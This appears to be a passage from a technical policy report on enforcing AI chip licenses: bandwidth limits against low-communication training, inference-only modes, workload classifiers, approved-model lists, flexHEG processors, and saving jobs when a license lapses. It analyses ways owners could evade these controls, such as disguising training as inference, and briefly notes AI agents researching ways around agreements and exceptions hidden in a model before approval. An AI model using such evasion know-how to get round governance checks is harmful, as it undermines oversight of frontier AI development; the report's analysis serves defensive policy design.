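In low-communication training, pods work alone for many steps before exchanging anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each pod starts with the same model, trains it on its own text for perhaps 100 steps, and calculates how much each weight has changed in total. The pods then average these changes, apply the result to the shared model, and start again. This cuts traffic about a hundredfold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while the chips keep working.

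The pods' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Scher and Thiergart report that a model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. At 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500.

Compressing the updates saves more bandwidth. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave. Each participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and took 30 training steps between exchanges. The participant then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and saved the remainder to add to the next update. Including the positions of the changes, each update took about 0.22 bits per parameter,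 146 times less than a full 32-bit update.

Rahman reports that the participants' chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. If the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, each round took about 12 minutes and a participant's uploads averaged about 22 megabits a second, which a good home connection can easily handle.

As of May 2026, this was the largest published run of its kind. The table compares it with two earlier internet-trained models and with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data center. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

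| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6×10^22 | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3×10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8×10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, scoring 80.6% to 84.3% on one of everyday reasoning. Different training data may explain part of the gap in either direction. The result shows that slow links need not ruin a model of this size. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4.

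The method would work very well under the Commerce Department's proposed limit, which would make ordinary training almost 70 times slower. With the same 16 pods of 256 chips and a 100-billion-parameter model, thirty steps take about three minutes. Each pod then sends 2.7 gigabytes, which takes less than three seconds at 1 gigabyte a second, and receives the updates from the other 15 pods in about 41 seconds. Even if the chips stopped work during the exchange, they would keep about 80% of their speed. If the limit applied only to outgoing data, as the proposal's wording allows, the loss would be close to zero.

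Frontier training would need many more pods. Performing Grok 4's 5×10^26 training operations in 180 days would take about 80,000 H100s, or about 315 pods of 256, before any losses. Rahman estimates that averaging the work of so many separate copies usually causes the largest loss, although larger models seem to lose less. His simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters, so its results for hundreds of copies are extrapolations.

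New methods continue to appear. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets pods work independently and, according to Rahman's summary, merges their updates once enough pods have reported. Different kinds of chips can take part in the same run, so an owner could combine lapsed pods with older chips that never needed a license. In November, *SPICE* (2026) tested another method on eight chips with limited bandwidth, though its models had only 134 million and 551 million parameters.

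Link limits are also less effective against later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results, so the chips spend much of their time generating text, which different pods can do separately. Scher and Thiergart warn that if most training computation is used to generate data this way, link limits may no longer slow training much.

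### How tight the limit would have to be

In April 2026, Ansari gave limits built into chips his lowest grade, "speculative". He wrote that the literature contained no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. That question now has a partial answer, some of which already existed when he wrote.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart worked through an example using Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training would need 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. They assumed that low-communication methods could reduce this 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. Text inference would need at most 85 kilobytes a second. They suggested a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second per pod, which would leave room for inference but make even low-communication training about 100 times slower.

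That is 8,000 times stricter than the Commerce Department's example, but it may still fall short of their target. If the 16 pods in the earlier example used Covenant-72B's compression, each would need about six hours to upload the results of three minutes' work, making training more than 120 times slower. Taking 500 steps between exchanges could reduce the slowdown to seven or eight times, as long as a central server merged the updates so that each pod downloaded no more than it uploaded. The longer gaps would also make the training less effective, but nobody has measured by how much at this scale.

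Rahman's May 2026 analysis covers a wider range of speeds. He assumes that the developer has two years to train a model and that each group of chips is no more powerful than 16 H100s. The next table shows the cheapest hardware he found for matching 10^25 operations of training in a normal data center.

| Internet connection per group | Groups needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 16 | $13 million |
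| 300 | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

At 100 megabits a second, training costs about three times as much as it would in one place. The cost rises steeply as the speed drops from 30 to 10 megabits, where the chips start to spend nearly all their time waiting for data. A limit of 1 gigabyte a second equals 8,000 megabits, far above anything in the table. Rahman writes that fixed pods would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs, but by his own figures that could be true only if the limit were hundreds of times lower than the one the Commerce Department suggested.

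Training across small groups of chips gets harder at larger scales. To reach 10^26 operations over 100-megabit connections, Rahman's developer needs $3.8 billion of hardware. Each pair of groups has too little memory for a suitably large model, so the developer trains a small one on far too much text. The resulting model is about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2×10^25 operations in one data center, roughly GPT-4's scale. Only a twelfth of the computation is useful. Small groups and slow links together therefore hinder frontier training much more than either does alone.

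Neither analysis settles the other half of Ansari's question. Weather models and some physics simulations also exchange large amounts of data between chips, and a limit of 1 to 10 megabits would probably stop them from running across several pods. Any limit would also need to be revised regularly as compression improves. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues, whom Ansari quotes, doubt that link limits will be useful in the long term.

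For a deliberate halt, a government could impose such a limit sooner with external equipment. Scher and Thiergart propose network hardware with a visible switch between fast and slow modes, which inspectors and security cameras could check. They think it could be ready within two years and would work with existing chips, though it might also need metal enclosures to block hidden radio transmitters. At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days, so they would permit a brief period of fast transfer perhaps every 48 hours. The pods could also exchange training updates during that period, but in the example above they would take about 29,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in published tests. The equipment wouldn't work for smuggled chips, because their owners won't admit inspectors.

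*SPICE* capped each chip's network connection and disabled all the other routes between chips, so that no data could bypass the cap. Someone testing the limit on a lapsed pod should instead leave every route open, try to send as much data as possible over all of them at once, and measure the total that gets out.

### What inference on large models loses

A model that fits inside one pod can answer text questions at nearly full speed, since the answers use little bandwidth. A model larger than the pod slows down. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in an eight-chip H100 server. If a lapse closed every link, each chip could hold a model of at most 40 billion parameters at that precision, or 80 billion at one byte each, and a model that size would leave no memory for conversations.

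If the chips keep slow links, the owner can still run a larger model, but answers take much longer. Normally, 16 chips might share the work of every layer, reading their parts of the weights at the same time. Memory speed would then allow up to about 66 tokens a second for one conversation. But each chip exchanges roughly 16 megabytes for every token, so with 64 conversations and links of 1 gigabyte a second, each conversation would get only about one token a second. The owner could instead give each chip whole layers, which needs much less communication. The chips would then work on each token one after another, producing about four tokens a second per conversation. With enough conversations to keep every chip busy, the service could still handle many customers.

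Images and video need far more bandwidth than text. A 500-megabyte CT scan would take half a second to enter a pod at 1 gigabyte a second. At 1 megabit a second, it would take more than an hour, even if the pod received nothing else.

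## Allowing inference only

A pod with slow outside links can still run inference but adds little to a large training run. An inference-only mode would separate the two uses directly. After a lapse, the chip would run finished models at full speed but block changes to any model's weights. Hospitals could still use models to read scans and banks could still check payments for fraud, but new training would stop.

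Allowing only inference fits the aim of a deliberate halt more closely than any other lapsed mode. It would also make mistakes less harmful. If an owner's renewal failed to arrive on a Friday, the owner would lose a weekend of training but no customers. A government that withheld licenses could delay another country's AI projects without switching off its services. Like other partial restrictions, this mode doesn't suit stolen chips.

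The drawback of allowing only inference is that the chip has to distinguish it from training. The chip can halt, slow down or close its links without any information about the job it is running.

### Why the arithmetic looks the same

In one layer of a neural network, the chip multiplies a grid of numbers X, with one row per token, by a grid of weights W. The result, Y = XW, goes on to the next layer. Inference repeats this for every layer until an answer comes out. Training begins with exactly the same forward pass, then works backward from the error. For each layer, the chip receives a grid G, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in each number in Y. It then does two more multiplications (the T means that rows and columns trade places):

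- XᵀG gives the gradient, from which the chip works out how to change each weight.
- GWᵀ gives the grid to pass back to the layer before.

The backward pass consists of two computations, each of which takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For every token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes four. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running only the forward pass on it.

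A chip's matrix unit multiplies two matrices the same way whether they are for training or inference. Designers can't simply block the transposed matrices that training uses, because inference also uses them when a model compares each token with earlier ones. Only the last phase of a training step, the optimizer update, is a different kind of work. In it, the chip adds corrections to the model's weights, which takes little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic.

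Small pods with slow outside links restrict the size of a job without having to identify it. In Scher and Thiergart's example, even low-communication training needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as text inference, so a bandwidth limit can allow inference while blocking training across pods. But the owner can still train anything that fits inside a pod, including a new version of a dangerous model, unless the chip can recognize training and stop it.

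### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to slow one kind of work on a chip without slowing the rest. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that the company wanted to sell to gamers. That February, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected signs of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, while games ran normally.

In March, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on some cards. It introduced a revised limiter in May and added it to more expensive models. Miners recovered much of the lost speed within about three months, by August, and all of it after about a year, in May 2022. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, which left the limiter with little use.

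An inference-only mode would be harder to enforce than a limit on Ethereum mining. Ethereum miners all had to perform the same published calculation, whereas developers keep changing their training methods. A company or government that wants a frontier model also has far more at stake than a miner, who stood to gain a few dollars a day from each card.

The accidental release is also a warning. Petrie notes that if a manufacturer signs one flawed version of its firmware, owners who have not updated past it can keep using it indefinitely. An owner whose license has lapsed would have a strong reason not to update.

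### Recognizing training by its pattern

Chips already report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and a program can learn which patterns go with training. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for classifiers built from records of MIT's Supercloud computing cluster, covering ten model designs. Those classifiers separated AI training from other computing in general, so the figure doesn't show how well they would separate it from inference. The records also came from users who had no reason to hide their work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, cautions that such findings may not apply to frontier workloads in production.

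Newer classifiers do better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine standard readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training. It mistook other work for training in 3.1% of cases. If those errors fell evenly on every service, a lapsed chip would wrongly restrict each one for about 44 minutes a day. More likely, they would cluster, repeatedly stopping a few services and leaving most undisturbed. The chip could wait for several alarms before acting, but that wouldn't help a service whose normal pattern resembles training.

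In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in the classifier's training data. The optimizer update stood out most, because the chip draws noticeably less power while it waits for memory during that step. An owner can't falsify the probe's readings in software. But somebody has to install the probe and probably guard it, so it can't be used on a smuggled chip.

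Both teams also tested their methods on disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that ran on several chips, in servers of up to eight chips. It caught only 43% to 87% of attempts by opponents who had studied its previous version. Gargiulo and Kulp caught their hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at it, though a new disguise may need another rule.

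Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, so an operator who escaped detection would still train at 31% to 72% of normal speed, well above the 16% that would keep 100,000 chips under 10^26 operations in 180 days. Pattern recognition therefore hinders frontier training only if it catches nearly all disguised training. Having more chips to check may not make a large run much easier to detect, because chips that share a job tend to produce similar readings, and a disguise that works on one could work on thousands.

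The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on three protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed channel that carries the readings to the monitor, and a secure start for the monitoring program. If the chip ran the classifier itself, the channel would be short and easier to protect. But the classifier would need updates to keep up with new training methods, and the owner of a lapsed chip could refuse to install them.

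### A list of approved models

The chip could instead check the model before running it. A regulator would sign a list of fingerprints, each a short code calculated from a model's weights and the program that runs them. When the owner loads a model, the chip calculates its fingerprint and runs the model only if that fingerprint is on the list. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a model in the middle of training never matches. The chip must also protect the memory that holds the weights so that they can't be changed after the check.

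Petrie proposes scattering security blocks, which are small license-checking circuits, throughout a chip. He mentions licenses limited to particular weights or approved workloads as future work for these blocks.

Such a list would barely affect a hospital that uses a standard scan-reading model. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month would need a licensed chip for the retraining and a new signature each time. A laboratory's own simulation programs would stop unless somebody had signed them too. The regulator can sign a fingerprint without seeing the weights, which protects trade secrets, but it would then have to trust the owner's description of the model or require a test of it.

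### A second processor that checks each job

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

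Under the proposal, a device whose license isn't renewed could fall back on a "baseline ruleset". Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, because it guarantees the owner some computing whatever the license provider decides. The ruleset could allow any work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, as long as the processor can confirm that the cluster is small and its outside links are slow. In larger clusters it could allow only signed work, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place, or a common simulation.

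If regulators signed most of the popular models, most inference chips could run without an operating license from the start. Only owners who wanted to develop models would apply for one. Everyone else would have no license to lose, so a clerical error could not cut off a hospital's AI service.

That guarantee is hard to take back. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that regulators could not reliably make owners update the baseline, so any loophole in it might stay open for the life of the chip. A model that proved dangerous years later would stay approved. Regulators could put an expiry date on each approval, but they could then stop a service again by letting its approval lapse.

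*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same series, considers how the processor would check a job. Detailed logs would let auditors find violations afterward but wouldn't prevent them. Pattern recognition would be prone to the errors described above. The processor could also limit programs to a fixed set of functions that excludes those needed for training. Or developers could declare each operation, and the processor could recompute random samples to confirm that the chip did what was declared.

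A fixed set of functions looks like the simplest way to allow only inference. The chip would need to load an approved model, read a prompt and write tokens, and owners would adapt their software to those functions. Owners would have more freedom if developers instead declared the chip's operations in advance and a processor checked them. That processor would ideally be as powerful as one of the 192 main processing blocks on a Blackwell chip. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and which weights they use depends on the text. Developers could not declare every operation of these models in advance, so the processor would have to check the operations as they happened.

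Keeping records is a burden mainly for large jobs. At the report's rough estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip per second, 100,000 chips working on one model would add a gigabyte to the log every second, while eight chips serving a hospital would add 80 kilobytes.

In April 2025, the same report suggested that $10 million to $100 million could pay for a working version compatible with leading chips. It estimated that the declaration language and checking system would take about 20 person-years, and an open-source processor design 10 to 40 person-years.

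Even a perfect guarantee processor can't track an answer once it leaves the device. Petrie and colleagues list the real beneficiary of a job among the things such a processor can't verify. For example, it can't distinguish writing code for a bank from writing code for a forbidden training project.

### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

Some of the inference that continues after a lapse may be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the model's weights to make better attempts more likely. The updated model then generates new attempts. Only the adjustment step changes the weights, and the rest is mostly inference, done with the same software that serves customers.

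Generating answers often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In the paper's own runs, which produced shorter answers, generation took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at length. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports training runs on models with 32 billion parameters. With answers limited to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for coding and 91% for mathematics. It took more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more.

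The share of arithmetic is smaller, because memory speed limits a chip that is writing text. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computation into three parts:

total = generating attempts + updating weights + scoring attempts

If the chips do two operations per weight for each token they generate and six for each token they train on, and scoring takes almost no computation, generation accounts for 2/8, or a quarter, of the arithmetic. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, generation's share rises to 8/14, or 57%. A regulator who counts only the operations used to update weights would miss the operations used for generation.

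These shares cover the reinforcement-learning stage, and developers rarely publish how much of a model's training that stage takes. If reinforcement learning took half of a project's chip time, and generation took 85% of that half, the developer could move more than 40% of the project to inference-only chips.

Many developers already separate the two jobs. In He and colleagues' system, some chips only generate attempts and others only train, and the training chips send the generating chips new weights after each step. The generating chips can use weights that are one step old without hurting the result. The two groups don't have to be in the same building. In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, another model with 32 billion parameters, by collecting attempts over the internet from contributors' chips while a central cluster updated the weights.

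The chips that write the attempts send out only text but have to receive new weights, so most of the traffic is incoming. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. Under the Commerce Department's example limit of 1 gigabyte a second, a pod could load new weights in about a minute. *SortedRL* (2026) puts one round of generation for a leading model of this size at 15 to 20 minutes, so the wait would hardly matter. At Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit a second, loading the weights would take six days. A limit on outgoing data alone would not slow this kind of training, so the incoming limit is the important one for an inference-only mode.

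A designer could also limit how often a lapsed pod can load new weights, because a service may keep the same model for weeks, while reinforcement learning replaces it several times an hour. Suppose the limit were once every 48 hours. One training run shown by He and colleagues covers 320 steps, which would take about four and a half days at 20 minutes each. With a two-day wait before every step, the run would take 21 months. The operator could reduce the delay by taking several steps with each batch of attempts, but He and colleagues warn that excessively old attempts flood training with obsolete signals.

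An approved-model list would be stricter still, since every update creates a model that nobody has signed.

FlexHEG devices could also count generation toward a training limit. Each device would send data with a record of the operations used to produce it, and the training chips would add those operations to their own total. The record would leave out attempts the operator discarded, and it would be lost if the text left the system as an ordinary answer and later came back as training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests that an auditor should vouch for large amounts of outside data, or that the device should hold the data back, in some cases for months. Neither safeguard works if the training runs on older chips with no guarantee processor.

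### Synthetic data and research agents

A model that never changes can still help train its successor by generating worked solutions, practice problems or corrected code for it to learn from. This needs no new weights, fast links or unapproved software. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 16 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B generate about 1,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 100,000 lapsed chips could generate 540 billion tokens a day, and could match the amount of text Meta used to train LLaMA-2-70B in under four days.

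Quality is a bigger constraint than quantity, though, because a model that learns only from an older model's text tends to pick up the older model's mistakes. Synthetic data is most useful where a program can check it, as in mathematics and coding, because the developer can then discard wrong answers and keep solutions that the older model finds only occasionally.

The same fleet could run about 125,000 AI agents, each continuously writing 50 tokens a second. Agents can write training software, check it for errors and plan experiments. Scher and Thiergart worry that a country might use AI systems to get around an agreement, for example by researching better ways to train over slow links. Any improvement would make the remaining training chips more productive.

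Agents can't find out whether a new training method works without training a model. If the licenses for all the large clusters have lapsed, they can test the method only on small models, and those results don't always hold for large ones. The shortage of experiments would probably slow research on training methods more than any restriction on the agents.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss training models to refuse to help break international agreements. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because a developer can train the refusal out. An approved-model list would make it somewhat stronger, since the altered model would no longer match the approved fingerprint and would not run on a lapsed chip. A developer could still hide an exception in the model before submitting it for approval.

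### Owners with and without licensed chips

How much an inference-only mode hinders training depends on what other chips the owner can use. The table shows how each method would affect training on the lapsed chips, and how it would affect an owner who uses them to generate attempts for training on other chips.

| Method | Main requirements | Training on lapsed chips | Generating attempts for a model in training |
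|---|---|---|---|
| Small pods with slow outside links | A limit on every route, in both directions | Continues within each pod | Stops only if the incoming limit is very tight |
| Pattern recognition | Genuine readings, a protected classifier, regular updates | Stops when the chip recognizes it | Continues |
| Approved models | A signed list, protected memory | Stops | Stops |
| FlexHEG | A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Depends on the rules it enforces | Depends on the rules it enforces |

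None of the methods prevents an approved model from writing synthetic data or doing research.

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for reinforcement learning, with 85% of the chip time spent generating attempts, and the provider stops renewing 8,500 of the licenses. If the lapsed chips may run any model, they can generate all the attempts while the other 1,500 update the weights, and the run continues at close to its old speed. If the lapsed chips may run only approved models, they can't contribute, and the other 1,500 have to do all the work at about 15% of the old speed.

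Pretraining is hurt more, because the lapsed chips can't contribute to it directly. But the owner can move customer services onto them, which frees licensed chips for training. An inference-only mode is therefore a mild restriction for an owner who still has many licensed chips, unless it also blocks running models whose weights are still changing.

An owner with no other chips can't train a new frontier model if the method catches nearly all training or the pods are small enough. The owner could still make existing models more useful by giving them better tools and more time to work on each answer. The owner could also stockpile synthetic data for when the licenses return.

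The condition "no other chips" has to cover rented chips and any sold before licensing began. In reinforcement learning, updating the weights can take a small share of the chips, and He and colleagues trained one of their 32-billion-parameter models on just 64 GPUs. A modest stock of old hardware could therefore do the updates while a large fleet of chips with lapsed licenses generated the attempts the model learns from.

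### Testing an inference-only mode

A tester should first check whether the chip can still change a model's weights. The tester loads a small model, lets the license lapse, runs an ordinary training program for an hour and compares the weights before and after. Measuring speed alone is not enough, because a slow chip can still train. The tester repeats the check for training from scratch, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in every number format. If the chip relies on pattern recognition to detect training, the tester also counts the training steps it completes before the restriction takes effect.

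If the chip uses an approved-model list, the tester also needs to try loading an unsigned model, then a signed model with one weight altered. The chip should refuse both.

Services need a longer trial. The tester compares their speed with their speed on a licensed chip, then runs a varied set of them for several weeks and counts how often the chip wrongly stops one. The set should include unusual services, because they are the most likely to resemble training.

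Independent specialists should then try to disguise training as inference. They should report both how often the chip detects it and how much useful training they can do undetected. If their best undetected method runs at 31% of normal speed, the regulator should use 31% as the fraction of speed left in the residual-capacity formula.

The last test is a joint training run in which licensed chips update the model's weights and lapsed chips generate the attempts it learns from. The tester measures how long new weights take to load and how many training steps the run completes each day, then repeats the run with every chip licensed and again with the lapsed chips removed. If the joint run is nearly as fast as the fully licensed one, the lapsed chips are still contributing about as much to training as they would with a license.

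## Interrupting running jobs safely

A chip will usually enter its lapsed mode in the middle of a job, whichever mode the designer chooses. The firmware design in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* has no step for saving work before the chip halts. Unsaved work stays in the chip's memory, and the owner can't retrieve it without a read-out path.

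A lapse should do less damage than a hardware failure, because operators can see it coming days ahead on the meter. A designer can set aside the last part of every license as a drain window, in which the chip finishes or saves its current work and accepts no new work. A half-hour window would take up 0.27% of a 7.7-day license. A drain window is much shorter than the grace period an honest owner might get after a failed renewal.

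### From warning to lapsed mode

The table lists the steps in order. The driver is the software a server uses to operate its chips, the scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to those chips, and a load balancer spreads users' requests across servers.

| Step | Who acts | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warn | The chip alerts the driver, which tells the scheduler and the owner | Jobs stop with no warning in the log |
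| 2. Refuse new work | The scheduler, or the load balancer for a live service | The log shows jobs that started after the warning |
| 3. Finish short requests | The program that serves users | Users get errors or half an answer |
| 4. Save a checkpoint | The training program, or the driver if the program can't | Some chips' parts are missing or belong to a different training step |
| 5. Copy it off the chip | The driver, through the server to storage | The files are incomplete when the window closes |
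| 6. Confirm it | The owner's storage software | Checksums differ, or a trial load fails |
| 7. Enter the lapsed mode | The chip | A test program still runs at full speed |

Only the last step, the switch to lapsed mode, needs protection from the owner, since an owner gains nothing by blocking the warning or skipping the save. But a chip can't easily distinguish new work from old, so an owner could spend the whole window for saving on ordinary training, and the regulator should count that window as time at full speed. The chip must enter lapsed mode when the window ends, whether or not the save has worked. If it waited for the owner to confirm the checkpoint, an owner could keep full speed indefinitely by never confirming.

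Microsoft's cloud handles planned maintenance in much this way. According to Microsoft's *Azure Metadata Service*, the system announces an event and the earliest time it can start. The customer's software prepares, and can then approve the event to start it sooner. Without approval, the event goes ahead at the announced time. Once one machine approves an event, Microsoft lets it proceed for every machine involved. A chip designer should change this rule, because a chip that finished early could cut off another that was still copying.

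Warnings can also be missed or arrive too late. Microsoft turns off its warning service for customers whose software hasn't checked it for 24 hours, and recommends checking once a second. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives notice before it reclaims spot machines, which are spare capacity that it rents out cheaply and can take back at any time. However, AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* warns that the interruption sometimes comes before the notice. A chip can avoid this problem by displaying its remaining allowance at all times and repeating the warning as the allowance runs down.

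The warning should say that a license is running out, because existing software might otherwise treat the chip as broken. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), automatically removing faulty machines and restarting the job resolved most of the failures that gave an explicit error. These fixes resolved 73.1% of all incidents in one production job and 56.8% in another. If such a system removed a chip because its license was about to lapse, it might move the job to another chip whose license had an hour left. If a new license arrives during the drain window, the chip should cancel the warning so that the scheduler can send it work again.

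Some stops will still come without notice. Petrie suggests that, to deter tampering, a chip might discard the rest of its license if its meters give different readings. If the drain window is part of that license, the chip loses that too, and a faulty meter could stop an honest owner's job instantly. Owners therefore need to save their work regularly, as they already do to guard against hardware failures.

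### What a training checkpoint contains

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a training job needs to resume where it stopped: the model's weights, the state of the optimizer (the part of the program that adjusts the weights) and the current position in the training data. Without that position, the job might skip some text or train on it twice.

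Of the 16 bytes of memory per parameter that training commonly uses, the two for the gradient don't need saving, because the next step calculates a new one. That leaves 14. For Llama 3.1 405B:

405 billion parameters × 14 bytes = 5.67 trillion bytes, or about 5.7 terabytes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's storage system could sustain 2 terabytes a second, fast enough to save the checkpoint in about 3 seconds. At 100 gigabytes a second, saving it would take about a minute. The checkpoint for a model with 2 trillion parameters would be 28 terabytes and take 14 seconds to save at the higher speed or nearly five minutes at the lower one.

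Writing to storage is usually the slowest part of a save. Divided among 16,384 chips, the 5.7 terabytes come to about 350 megabytes each, which PCIe can carry in a few thousandths of a second. Training doesn't have to stop for the whole save. In DeepSeek's cluster, described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the chips copy their state to the servers' ordinary memory, and the servers write it to storage while training continues.

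The chip must not slow its links until the copy is finished. O'Gara and colleagues list saving checkpoints among the main uses of PCIe, so a chip that throttled PCIe at the start of the drain window would slow its own save. If the 5.7 terabytes are spread evenly over 64 pods of 256 chips, each pod holds about 89 gigabytes. The copy would take a minute and a half under the Commerce Department's example limit of 1 gigabyte a second per pod, but eight days under Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit a second.

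A complete checkpoint can still be useless. In one case, Salpekar and colleagues traced a fault to 32 parameters out of 2 trillion whose values had suddenly jumped above 10 million. A checksum only confirms that the stored file matches what the chip sent, so it would not catch this. The owner should keep at least one older checkpoint until the new one has passed a trial run.

### The cost of a stop without warning

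Large training jobs already survive frequent interruptions. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The job still spent more than 90% of the time training, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

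How much work an unannounced stop destroys depends on how often the job saves. Let δ be the time training pauses for each save, M the average time between failures and T the time between saves. Saving takes up about δ/T of the total time. A failure can come at any point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, as *GoCkpt* (2025) also assumes, and failures waste about T/(2M) of the total. The sum of the two is smallest when:

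T = √(2δM)

This is the Young–Daly formula, which *SPARe* (2026) traces to papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. For the Llama 3 run, M was about 3.1 hours, counting only unexpected interruptions. If each save paused training for 3 seconds, the best interval would be about 4.3 minutes, and a stop without warning would destroy a little over two minutes of work on average. If each save took a minute, the best interval would be 19 minutes and the average loss almost ten minutes. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off for pauses of 15 to 45 seconds, with the wasted time falling at first and then rising as the interval grows.

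Bigger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which is about one every two and a half hours at eight GPUs per server. For 100,000 GPUs, they give a failure every 18 minutes. But *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 minutes, and scaling Meta's 32,000-GPU rate in proportion to the number of GPUs would give about 50 minutes.

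At one failure every 18 minutes, restarting becomes the main problem. Restarting all 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, so an ordinary job would make progress only 44% of the time. *SPARe* recommends a different formula when restarts cost more than lost work. With R as the restart time, it is:

T = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(M + R))

For a one-minute save, this gives an interval of about 8.6 minutes, compared with 6 minutes from Young–Daly.

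Meta's remedy is to divide the job into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and it copies the latest state from a healthy group. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%. With those copies available, the job writes a full checkpoint to storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, which is longer than the average time between failures. This interval is reasonable for hardware faults, which rarely hit every group at once. But if every chip's license lapsed together without warning, all the copies would become unavailable. The job would have to restart from the last checkpoint in storage and would lose an average of 17 minutes of training, or about 28,000 chip-hours.

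The next table compares four published intervals, including one for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

| Training system | Time between saves | Average loss in a stop without warning |
|---|---|---|
| *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 33 minutes | 17 minutes |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
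| *From Detection to Recovery*, 504 GPUs | 2.2 hours | 59 minutes |

Every figure except the last is half the interval. The last is a measured average over 23 abnormal stops, slightly below the 66 minutes that half the interval would give.

### Saving a job from outside

Some programs can't save their own state, and a cloud company can't rewrite its customers' programs to add that ability. In those cases, the driver has to save the job without the program's help.

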